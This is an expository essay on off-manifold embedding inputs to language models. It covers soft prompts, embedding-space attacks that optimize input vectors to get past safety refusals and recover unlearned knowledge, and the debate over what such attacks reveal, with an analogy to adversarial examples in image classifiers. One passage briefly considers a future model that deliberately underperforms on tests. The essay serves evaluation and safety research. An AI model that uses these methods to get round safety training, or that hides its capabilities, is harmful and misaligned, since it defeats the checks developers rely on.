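# What a language model's behavior on off-manifold embedding inputs reveals about its normal behavior

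## Embedding inputs that correspond to no token

A language model computes on vectors (lists of numbers), which usually come from text. Anyone who runs the model can instead supply vectors directly, including ones that correspond to no word or piece of a word. Researchers call these inputs off-manifold because they lie outside the region that real text produces. They use such inputs to adapt models to new tasks, break safety training and measure what a model can do. They disagree about what the resulting behavior shows about the same model on ordinary text, partly because "off-manifold" and "normal behavior" each have several meanings.

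### From a sentence to the first layer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. That number selects one row of a table called the embedding matrix. The row is the token embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes for one family of downloadable models: 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers, which makes a table of about 579 million entries. Training sets these entries together with the model's other weights.

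The first layer receives the rows in order, and the model doesn't use the token numbers after that. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the software picks a token, and the process repeats with that token appended.

So the table is the only step that requires the input to be tokens, and software can bypass it. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for vLLM, a program that runs language models, explains how. The user sends a grid of numbers with one row per position, and the server inserts those rows among the rows that come from text. The operator has to switch the option on, and the page advises doing so only for trusted users, because a grid of the wrong shape can crash the program. A person typing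 into a chat window can't send such a grid.

Even when the input includes vectors that correspond to no token, the model outputs ordinary tokens, and the embedding table converts each one to a vector for the next step. A model that starts from a few off-manifold vectors therefore soon processes them alongside a growing number of ordinary token embeddings.

A language model can extract information from vectors outside its embedding table. Google trained Gemma 3 partly on images, using vectors from an image encoder in place of token embeddings. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, did something similar with speech, but without changing the language model's weights. They trained a single linear layer to map a speech encoder's output to input vectors for Gemma-3-4B, which then transcribed clean recordings with 2.98% of words wrong, compared with 4.05% for the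 speech system's own decoder. They also fed speech to two models trained only on text. The speech vectors lay far from every row of the embedding table.

### Soft prompts and embedding-space attacks

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors optimized by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed it as a substitute for retraining that takes fewer resources. They put *p* trainable vectors in front of the *n* embeddings of a text and passed all *p* + *n* vectors through the model as usual. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors contained 20,480 numbers.

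Researchers optimize vectors instead of words because gradient descent works by small changes, and a vector can move by any amount in any direction. A search over text has to try substituting whole tokens. The vector may start as a copy of a real token's embedding, but the first update usually moves it away from that embedding.

What the optimizer minimizes is simple to write down. Let *P* be the soft prompt, *x* the text that accompanies it, and *y*₁ … *y*ₖ the tokens of the output that the experimenter wants. Then

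loss(*P*; *x*, *y*) = − [ log p(*y*₁ | *P*, *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *P*, *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₖ | *P*, *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁) ]

The loss is small when the model gives each target token a high probability. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used this objective to make models grade chatbot replies more like people do. The accompanying text was a grading rubric and a piece of dialogue, and the target was the rounded average score from three human raters. Putting 32 trained vectors in front of this text raised agreement with the raters in all twelve combinations of model and rating scale.

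Nothing in the formula rewards staying near a row of the table. The vectors go wherever the target becomes likely, and there may be no way back to words. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, point out that a vector absent from the table has no exact token to turn back into, and they use this to hide a company's instructions to its chatbot from people who steal them. (They also use "soft prompt" more loosely, for the embeddings of any prompt, ordinary text included. The narrower sense, in which the vectors are the product of optimization, is the one that matters for off-manifold inputs.)

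An embedding-space attack uses the same mathematics as a benign soft prompt and can differ from it only in its target, which is output that the model's training suppresses. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) targeted answers that safety training had taught models to refuse, and knowledge that developers had tried to delete from a model after training (unlearning). They added vectors beside the request, but an attacker can also shift the embeddings of the request itself.

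A more important difference is how many inputs the optimizer works on. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish an individual attack, which finds a separate *P* for each request, from a universal one, which finds a single *P* that minimizes the average

(1/*N*) × [ loss(*P*; input 1, target 1) + … + loss(*P*; input *N*, target *N*) ]

A universal soft prompt is one that researchers optimize in this way over many inputs and then test on inputs not used in the optimization. With a single request and target, the optimizer can write the answer into the vectors themselves (answer forcing). Testing on new inputs rules this out, because the soft prompt cannot have stored answers to questions that were not part of its optimization.

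### Why "the token manifold" is an idealization

The term "off-manifold" comes from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013). A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the surface of a globe does. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space. If someone photographs one vase and varies only the camera angle and the lighting, the photographs lie on a surface with only a few dimensions, and almost every other point in the space is static. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* cites a study of image patches three pixels wide and three pixels high. Each patch is described by nine numbers, but the patches fall close to a two-dimensional surface.

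A camera could take a photograph from an angle between those of two others, but a tokenizer can't produce anything between "cat" and "sat". The embedding table is a finite set of points, so far too many manifolds fit it. The points by themselves already count as a manifold of dimension zero, and a smooth curve can pass through all 201,088 of them, as can surfaces of higher dimension. Fefferman and colleagues therefore test whether the data fit a manifold within set limits on dimension, volume and reach. Reach is the largest distance within which every point off the manifold still has a single nearest point on it. Limiting it rules out sharp bends and places where the manifold nearly meets itself. The test's result can change with the limits chosen. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) makes the same point about language models, that the embedding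 matrix specifies where the tokens are and there is no prior reason to expect a manifold there.

Some researchers nonetheless describe token embeddings as lying on a manifold. *Chaos in reason* (2026) treats a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens as a static cloud of points and estimates its dimension from the distances between them. The estimate is well below the value for random vectors, and the paper describes the vocabulary as occupying a low-dimensional manifold. The measurement supports the claim that the points have structure, but it gives no information about the gaps between them, where soft prompts go.

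Only distance from the nearest row remains usable, and it has to be compared with the typical length of the model's embeddings. Kielian and colleagues measured the average length of a token embedding in six models and got values from 1.03 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 80.7 for Gemma-2-2B. A shift of one unit is therefore about as long as an average embedding in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but little more than 1% of that length in Gemma-2-2B.

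Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that a model's behavior between token embeddings could be jagged and hard to predict, because the embeddings are scattered in a very large space and the model processes only those points in training. This conjecture fits text-only models better than models like Gemma 3, which also trained on vectors from images. The speech experiments count against a strong form of it, since text-only models could process speech vectors too, although a trained layer had to learn to place those vectors where the model could use them.

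### Three ways to be off-manifold

An input is off the token set if at least one of its vectors doesn't match any row of the embedding table. Soft prompts are nearly always off-manifold in this sense.

An input is off natural text if every vector is a real token embedding but nobody would write the sequence. Patel and colleagues ran an automated search for a prompt to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which reached 81% accuracy with a small model. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is low when a second language model assigns high probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of naturalness. When they set the search to minimize perplexity alone, it produced "Options" followed by many repetitions of "Info", which is predictable but no more natural than the film-review prompt.

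Finally, later-layer activations can fall outside the range that text produces even when the input is ordinary. In activation steering, for instance, an experimenter changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations partway through the model. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any prompt could have produced the same state. Vocabulary and prompt length are both finite, so prompts can reach only separate points in activation space, and the paper proves that steering almost surely produces a state that is not one of them. The proof concerns exact equality, so a steered state could in principle be very close to a reachable one and behave the same. In their experiments, however, the steered states were well away from any match they could find.

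*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a statistical criterion, comparing altered activations with the distribution of activations the model produces on its normal inputs. By that standard, a state can be unnatural even if some bizarre string of tokens would produce it.

A toy model shows how these can differ. Its three tokens have two-dimensional embeddings: "the" is (0, 1), "cat" is (1, 0) and "sat" is (2, 1). The model adds up the first numbers of the vectors at three positions and ignores the second numbers. That sum is its only later-layer activation. Suppose the only sentence people ever write is "the cat sat", so the natural value of the sum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

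| Input | All vectors in the table? | Would anyone write it? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, cat, sat | yes | yes | 3 (natural) |
| cat, the, sat | yes | no | 3 (natural) |
| sat, sat, sat | yes | no | 6 (unnatural) |
| the, (1, 5), sat | no | not a text | 3 (natural) |
| the, (1.5, 0), sat | no | not a text | 3.5 (unnatural) |
| the, cat, sat, with 0.5 added to the sum | yes | yes | 3.5 (unnatural) |

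The vector (1, 5) is far from every token, but the model treats it exactly as it treats "cat", because the two differ only in the number that the model does not use. Grant and colleagues describe such differences with the null space of a weight matrix *W*, the set of all vectors *v* for which *Wv* = 0. Adding one of these vectors to an activation *h* leaves the product unchanged, since *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Unlike the toy model, real models carry the input vector forward from layer to layer, so a difference has no effect only if every later step ignores it.

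Three tokens can produce a sum of 6, but no text that people write does, so 6 fails only the statistical criterion of Grant and colleagues. A sum of 3.5 fails that criterion too, and it is also one of the holes that Mishra and colleagues describe, since the first number of every token is whole and no sequence of tokens can add up to 3.5.

### Four meanings of normal behavior

Different claims about what a model "normally" does are just as easy to confuse. For example, a soft prompt might get a chatbot to write a phishing email even though its developers trained it to refuse.

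Someone might want to know a model's tendency, meaning how likely it is to behave a certain way on ordinary text. An example is how often a chatbot writes a phishing email when people ask for one in plain words.

A model has a capability if some text, however unusual, would lead it to show that capability, for example by writing a convincing phishing email. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes to measure capabilities with soft prompts, by counting how many optimized vectors a model needs before its performance on a task reaches a set level or stops improving. A small number would mean that the behavior was easy to elicit with vectors. It would take a further argument to conclude anything about which wordings, if any, would elicit it.

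Mechanism concerns how the model computes its output, such as which internal steps turn a request for a phishing email into a refusal. Researchers usually investigate this by altering an activation and observing the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this method assumes the altered state is one the model could plausibly be in. Otherwise, the model may produce the expected output through steps it never uses in normal operation.

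The last target is vulnerability to text attacks, meaning whether an outsider with only a chat window can find words that get past the refusal. This differs from capability because such words must exist and the outsider must also be able to find them, despite training meant to prevent it. Mishra and colleagues warn against inferring this vulnerability from attacks that succeed with access to the model's internals. Their theorem covers vectors added to activations inside the model, so applying the warning to vectors fed in at the input is a natural extension of their result, not part of it.

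## Three views of what these inputs show

Suppose a soft prompt gets a chatbot to write a phishing email that it refuses to write when people ask in words. Some researchers would conclude that the model already had the ability and the soft prompt exposed it (the exposure view). Others would call the email largely an artifact of the optimization (the artifact view). Still others would treat the result as a stress test, useful if it helps predict how the model will respond to attacks in ordinary text (the stress-test view).

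### The exposure view

The argument starts from the fact that a soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model computes its response with the weights it already had. Retraining may teach a model something new, so a good score afterwards doesn't show that the original model had the ability. For this reason, *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* avoids even LoRA, a lightweight form of retraining that adds small trainable matrices to the weights.

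Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, support this with a result about attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in its input. Each position *j* has a relevance score *s*ⱼ, and a higher score gives it more weight in the combination. If a soft prompt vector with score *s*ₚ goes in front of a text of *n* tokens, the weight on position *j* becomes

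exp(*s*ⱼ) / [ exp(*s*ₚ) + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ) ]

A soft prompt adds a term to the denominator of every attention weight, which shrinks the weights on the text by the same factor. If one word had twice the weight of another, it still does. Petrov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts can bring out skills a model already has but may fail at tasks that need new patterns of attention. The ratios between weights stay exactly the same only while the text's attention scores are fixed. Those scores can change in later layers because the soft prompt has altered the vectors that determine them.

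The other part of the case is that searching for inputs by gradient descent doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right wording. Handwritten prompts can show that a model has an ability, but they can't show that it lacks one, because a prompt nobody tried might have worked. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* adds that the same kind of optimizer trained the model, and argues that a model trained this way cannot hide its workings from soft prompts. This would matter most for a future model that performed worse on tests than it could.

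I think "cannot" is too strong.

Unlike training, a soft prompt changes only the input and leaves the weights fixed. If a capability appears only for a very narrow range of inputs, the optimizer may have no gradient to follow toward them. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* lists sensitivity to the optimizer's settings among the method's limitations. This objection does not refute the weaker claim that a capability is hard to hide from this kind of search.

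Schwinn and colleagues call their attack an "interrogation" tool for models that have undergone unlearning. They put no limit on how far the embedding vectors may move, because they want to see the worst output the model can give. They also argue that sensitive information should stay out of reach however often someone tries to extract it. In some tests, the optimizer's target was only "Sure, the answer is". That phrase contains no answer, so if the model goes on to give a correct one, it probably came from the weights.

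### The artifact view

A text-only model receives only token embeddings as input during training, so no training example directly corrects its behavior on other vectors. An optimizer searching for a soft prompt accepts any vectors that make the target output likely. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy different regions of embedding space from natural language. They warn that comparing the two directly may mislead, and that prompts nobody can interpret could make models vulnerable to manipulation.

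*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* responds that the method is meant to exploit every way an input can affect the model. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know what any input could make the model do, but it is less helpful for learning what the model does with text, which may not be able to affect the model in the same ways.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that soft prompts and human-written prompts activate different parts of a model even when the outputs are similar. The soft prompts' vectors can't have appeared in training, so they infer that the pathways these vectors activate are unforeseen side effects of training. But they don't think the pathways are flukes, because some of the same internal units respond to machine-made prompts across different tasks.

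Auditors of unlearning face a more specific problem, which Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. An auditor wants to know whether some information is still in the model. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a successful attack on the odds:

odds after = odds before × [ p(success | information present) / p(success | information absent) ]

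Chen and colleagues argue that soft prompts are powerful enough to elicit any text, including text that was never in the training data. If so, an attack will almost always succeed whether or not the model was trained on the text, and success tells the auditor almost nothing. They describe such individual attacks as an extreme case of ordinary soft-prompt training, so it is no surprise if the model outputs the target text. The auditor also has to know that text in advance.

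### The stress-test view

A developer who wants to know whether any text can break a model's safety training can test only a tiny share of possible texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁰⁶ strings of 20 tokens. The worst behavior that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes attacking models in ways that users of a chat window can't, by changing embeddings, later activations or weights. The idea comes from safety engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough for several times the load they expect.

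For embeddings, there is a simple mathematical reason to expect a harsher test. Every sequence of *p* tokens is also a sequence of *p* vectors, so for any set of requests and targets

lowest loss with any *p* vectors ≤ lowest loss with any *p* tokens

If no 20 vectors could make the target answers likely, no 20 tokens in the same position could either. But the optimizer may miss the best vectors, and a text attack can be longer or span several messages, so a failed vector attack is evidence of safety, not proof. A successful vector attack shows even less about text attacks, because vectors can succeed where all text fails.

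The test's value therefore depends on evidence that models that do badly on it also tend to do badly against text attacks the testers haven't tried. This pattern could hold even if the two kinds of attack work differently inside the model. Che and colleagues suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, because their success rates vary together across models, but they acknowledge that the similarity may have limits. They also optimize each attack to work on any prompt, to rule out answer forcing.

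### The views mostly concern different targets

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "normal behavior". The exposure view is mainly about capability, and the stress-test view is mainly about vulnerability to text attacks. The artifact view is mostly about mechanism, although Chen and colleagues' version concerns whether a model still holds particular information.

All three views could be right about the phishing email. The chatbot may be able to write one, the soft prompt may have triggered that ability in a way that text never does, and the chatbot may still be easier to break with text than a rival that withstood the same optimization. None of this would show how often the chatbot writes phishing emails when people ask in plain words, because the optimizer searches for the input most likely to produce one. Measuring that frequency requires a sample of ordinary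 requests.

The views conflict when someone uses a result about one target to support a claim about another, for instance by arguing that a chat user could extract whatever a soft prompt extracts. Whether such an inference is sound depends on four factual questions.

### Whether training constrains behavior off the manifold

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied this by training small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, where every bias was equally likely. The best predictor for such data updates its estimate of the bias after each flip. After *k* heads in *n* flips, it gives heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

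Suppose the experimenter wants the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six flips with one head bring its estimate to 2/8, or 25%, and six with none bring it to 1/8, or 12.5%. No sequence of six flips gives exactly 20%, and the estimate keeps changing as new flips arrive. A soft prompt of six off-manifold vectors made the trained networks predict about as well as if they had known the bias from the start, which no input of six tokens could do.

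Training still limited what soft prompts could do. Genewein and colleagues next tried to adapt the networks to a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances of each. Retraining the weights succeeded, but soft prompts fell short, even with 25 vectors. After any sequence of flips, the ideal predictor's distribution over possible biases has a single peak, so it can't concentrate on both 20% and 80%. That proof covers only token inputs, but the soft prompts showed the same limitation.

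Training can't explain everything that soft prompts produce, however. With a soft prompt, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights came close to the best possible predictions of coin flips, although its predictions soon got worse on sequences longer than those used to optimize the prompt. Kervadec and colleagues had much less success using soft prompts to get factual answers from a randomly initialized language model, which at best gave the most common answer to a type of question. The difference between the tasks probably explains the difference in results. Predicting coin flips takes little more than averaging, which attention does even without training, but naming the continent to which an island belongs requires information that random weights don't contain.

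Developers can also build constraints into a model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that receives instructions about what to write through a separate input channel, which the text can't alter. Steering still worked in this model under soft prompts that stopped it from working in comparable models. Because the channel is part of the architecture, training alone doesn't explain the result.

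The exposure view is supported if soft prompts succeed only where training supplied the relevant skill or knowledge, and the artifact view is supported if they work equally well without it. The stress-test view requires only that training a model to resist text attacks usually makes it more resistant to vector attacks too.

### Whether the internal processing is shared

Different activations alone don't show whether a soft prompt makes the model produce its answer in an unusual way. A soft prompt that gets past a refusal to write a phishing email must change the steps that produce the refusal, but the model could then compose the email using the same steps as a less restricted model. Kervadec and colleagues say they don't know how the units typical of soft prompts contribute to correct answers.

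A more direct test would disable the components that produce a behavior on text and check whether the soft prompt still produces it. If the soft prompt stopped working, that would favor the exposure view and support using soft prompts to study mechanism. If it worked as well as before, the artifact view would be right about mechanism, though the model might still have the capability. The stress-test view is compatible with either result, but if soft prompts and text relied on the same components, that would be a reason to expect the view's predictions to hold for new models.

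### Whether the content comes from the model or the input

A soft prompt can hold a lot of content. Chen and colleagues optimize for a complete text that the auditor already knows, while Schwinn and colleagues often optimize for an opening phrase and let the model continue. The soft prompt could therefore be supplying the content in the first case even if it isn't in the second. But a model pushed to answer by an opening phrase may make something up, and Schwinn and colleagues didn't test whether their attack makes this more common.

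Testing a universal soft prompt on new questions rules out the possibility that the prompt stores the answers to those questions. It doesn't prove that the ability came from training, because the untrained transformer also did well on new sequences of coin flips. A better test would add a comparison model that never learned the relevant facts. If soft prompts produced correct answers to new questions only in the model that had learned the facts, the result would favor the exposure view. Equal success in both models would favor the artifact view and weaken any claim, under the stress-test view, that these inputs measure hidden knowledge.

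### Whether results carry over to text

According to *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, there is often, in principle, a token prompt with a similar effect to a soft prompt. The coin example shows how this could be true. Six flips can't convey a bias of 20%, but 1,000 flips with 200 heads bring the ideal predictor's estimate to 201/1,002, or 20.06%. Genewein and colleagues show that an ideal predictor has such a prompt for any single task its training covered, if the prompt can be long enough. However, a chatbot with safety training is not an ideal predictor of its original training data, and an attacker would still have to find the prompt.

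*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for doubt. Suppose one network turns an input *x* into a vector *φ*(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · *φ*(*x*). A second network uses *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every *x*, and an attack that changes *x* affects both equally. But adding a vector *δ* to the internal representation changes the first output by *w* · *δ* and the second by *w* · *Qδ*. If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the strongest attack of a given size on the first network has, on average, about √(2/(π*H*)) of its effect on the second, or about 1.5% for vectors of 2,880 numbers.

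Gupta and colleagues group soft prompts with attacks on representations, and found that soft prompts optimized to break one model's safety training mostly failed on other models. This suggests that soft prompts depend on geometry specific to one model. It isn't evidence about capability, because the two networks in the mathematical example behave identically on every ordinary input and the attack still fails to transfer. It also doesn't refute the stress-test view, which requires that a new attack on each model predict that model's weakness to text, but doesn't require a single soft prompt to work on every model.

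Converting soft prompts into text is a more direct test. The exposure view would be more plausible if thorough searches regularly found text with the same effect as a successful soft prompt, and the artifact view would be more plausible if they kept failing. To support the stress-test view, it would be enough to find that the models most easily broken by embedding attacks are also the most easily broken by new text attacks.

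## Evidence from image classifiers on leaving the data manifold

Researchers first distinguished between on-manifold and off-manifold inputs for image classifiers. In 2013, several groups found that changes to an image's pixels too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. One popular explanation is that a classifier learns what to do only near the manifold of natural images, and that the changes move the image off it. If so, adversarial examples reveal little about how a classifier handles ordinary photographs. The artifact view makes a similar claim about soft prompts.

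### Whether adversarial images leave the manifold

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural photographs lies, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they did know. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them, so six numbers determine the image for a given letter and font. They attacked classifiers by changing pixels, then searched for the six numbers that produced the closest match to each attacked image. The closest match was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same with real handwriting, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbors.

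The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any perturbation would leave a six-dimensional manifold at nearly a right angle, whether or not classifiers are especially weak off the manifold. The images have 784 pixels, and a random change to them has only about √(6/784), or 9%, of its length along any six given directions.

Attacks that stay on the manifold are more informative. To make them, Stutz and colleagues changed the numbers that generate an image instead of its pixels. For real datasets, they trained a network to generate images from short codes and changed the codes. They counted an altered image as an adversarial example only if its true label stayed the same. They found such examples, though with more difficulty, and the changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

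Stutz and colleagues then varied the amount of training data from 250 to 40,000 images. With more data, classifiers made fewer mistakes on new images, and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, the ability to handle new data from the same source. This is partly true by definition, since an on-manifold adversarial example is a natural image that the classifier gets wrong, but the result for pixel attacks is empirical. Unless training included attacked images, a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images gave almost no indication of how it would respond off the manifold.

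Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran a cleaner version of this experiment. Their classifier had to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program generated 66 million training images and could recompute the correct label after any change to a curve. The classifier got 98.75% of new images right. A pixel attack that was very hard to see cut this to 12.86%, but an attack on the numbers that generate the curve, which keeps the image on the manifold, cut it only to 94.8%, even at the most damaging of nine attack sizes. The drawings the classifier got wrong under this second attack tended to be ambiguous ones near the true boundary between the classes.

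### How far an attack has to move

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that leaving the manifold fools a classifier so easily because of the shape of its decision boundary, the surface where it switches from one label to another. Suppose that all natural images lie on a horizontal sheet of paper in the middle of a room. In their model, training pulls the boundary close to the sheet and nearly parallel to it, rather than forming an upright wall that cuts through the sheet between cats and guacamole. Training then bends the boundary into shallow dimples that pass below the cats and above the guacamole. The shortest way to get a cat labeled "guacamole" is therefore to move it straight down, away from every natural image, so the perturbation looks nothing like guacamole. They observed this shape directly in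 small networks with two or three input dimensions.

For real images, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Changing one number in the code and decoding the result gives one direction along the manifold. At each step of an attack, they kept only the part of the gradient along these directions or only the part at right angles to them. The table gives the distance each attack had to move the image, as a multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack. The last column is calculated rather than measured, and gives the distance expected for an attack restricted to the same number of random directions if the classifier were equally sensitive in all directions.

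| Images | Numbers per image | Manifold directions | On-manifold distance | Off-manifold distance | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

The off-manifold perturbations looked like faint noise around the object, while the on-manifold ones made the object look more like the target class. For instance, they recolored a plane and shortened its wings to make it more like a bird. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold changes were too small to see.

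Staying on the manifold made attacks four to six times as long. The last column suggests that most of this difference comes from the number of off-manifold directions, not from greater sensitivity to each one. A random vector in *n* dimensions has about √(*k*/*n*) of its length along any *k* of them, so an attack that can use only *k* random directions should have to move about √(*n*/*k*) times as far. On MNIST and ImageNet, the on-manifold attacks increased in length by less than this factor. Shamir and colleagues made a similar comparison for angles, and CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations were closer to a right angle with the manifold than random vectors would be.

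Classifiers are more sensitive in some directions than in others. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that removing seven of 784 directions from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing seven random directions made almost no difference. But the seven sensitive directions could run along the manifold or away from it, so the result doesn't support the dimpled manifold model. Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on video, also disagreed with the model in 2021 and discussed a "Stretchy Feature Model" alongside it, according to Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

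Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer test on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, giving both attacks the same number of directions. They restricted one attack to the 500 directions in which training images vary most and the other to the 500 in which they vary least. The first reduced accuracy to 12% and the second to 22%, so the classifier was more fragile in the directions in which natural images vary most.

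Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers by changing the codes of an image generator. Against ordinary classifiers, this did slightly more damage than a pixel attack on CIFAR-10 but less on MNIST. The difference was larger after adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against pixel attacks kept 50% accuracy under such an attack but only 9% under the generator attack. One trained against generator attacks kept only 3% under pixel attacks. The generator attack can change an image much more than the pixel attack can, so the 50% and 9% don't compare attacks of equal size. Still, training against either attack gave little protection from the other. This casts doubt on using one kind of attack to predict another, as the stress-test view does, though the same test would need to be run on language models.

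These results seem to contradict those of Kindermans and Staats, whose on-manifold attacks barely worked. The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the curve classifier had 66 million. The two papers also mean different things by "on-manifold". A flat space of 500 directions contains many images that no camera would produce, and an image generator can make unnatural images too.

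### Confident labels for noise

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask how much of image space a classifier assigns to each class. They started from random noise and changed it by gradient ascent until the classifier gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how widely the resulting images were spread. If λ₁ … λ_D are the variances of the images along the *D* principal directions, their measure is

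(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

which equals 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class score about 10. The images that a standard classifier confidently assigned to one class scored about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. People see only noise in them.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the region a classifier labels "cat" extends in almost every direction, every picture of a dog is close to some part of it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had lower dimension were also harder to attack, although even the most robust networks had regions of much higher dimension than natural images. Each search began with random noise and stopped as soon as the classifier was confident, so some of the spread in the results may be left over from the noise.

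Even so, the experiment shows that a confident label means little when an optimizer has chosen the input, because the optimizer could start from random points and still find inputs labeled "cat". With CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, the search worked as well for a caption of random letters as for real descriptions. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to using soft prompts to audit unlearning.

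### Directions that training never touches

A small calculation shows how training can leave a model with strong responses that have nothing to do with its data. Take a linear classifier with two inputs,

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and two training examples, (1, 0) with target 1 and (−1, 0) with target −1. The sign of the output is the predicted class. The data lie on the horizontal axis, so that axis is the manifold. Gradient descent on the squared error, with step size *η*, repeats the update

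*w* ← *w* − *η* × average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*) *x*

Each update is a multiple of *x*, and the second coordinate of every *x* is 0, so training never changes *w*₂. If the weights start at (0.2, 2) and *η* is 0.5, *w*₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and on toward 1, while *w*₂ stays at 2.

The trained classifier labels all its data correctly, but at (1, −0.6) its output is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is the wrong class. Starting from (1, 0), the class changes after a distance of 0.5 off the manifold, compared with 1 along it, because the second coordinate has a weight of 2 left over from initialization.

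When the input has many dimensions, many small leftover weights can have the same effect as a single large weight of 2. Suppose there are 100 unused directions, each with a leftover weight of 0.2. Changing each of those inputs by −0.06 lowers the output by 100 × 0.2 × 0.06 = 1.2, as before. No single input changes by much, which is also typical of adversarial images.

Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights a little at each step, removes the problem in this example. With decay strength *λ*, each step multiplies the unused weight by 1 − *ηλ*. If *λ* is 0.002, that factor is 0.999, and after 5,000 steps the unused weight shrinks from 2 to about 0.013. An off-manifold attack would then have to move the input a distance of about 74.

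*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a similar result for simple nonlinear networks in which training changes only the first layer. If the data lie in a flat subspace, the part of each first-layer weight vector at right angles to it stays at its initial value. With enough unused dimensions, perturbing any data point along the same direction can change its label, though the distance required varies. Smaller initial weights and weight decay both make the network more robust to these perturbations. In experiments with three-layer networks, smaller initial weights made attacks off the subspace harder but had almost no effect on attacks within it. The paper leaves the case of curved manifolds open.

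In the dimpled model, the same fragility comes instead from training itself, which builds up strong off-manifold responses because they make the decision boundary easier to bend. If so, weight decay wouldn't necessarily remove those responses.

### Perturbations that carry real features

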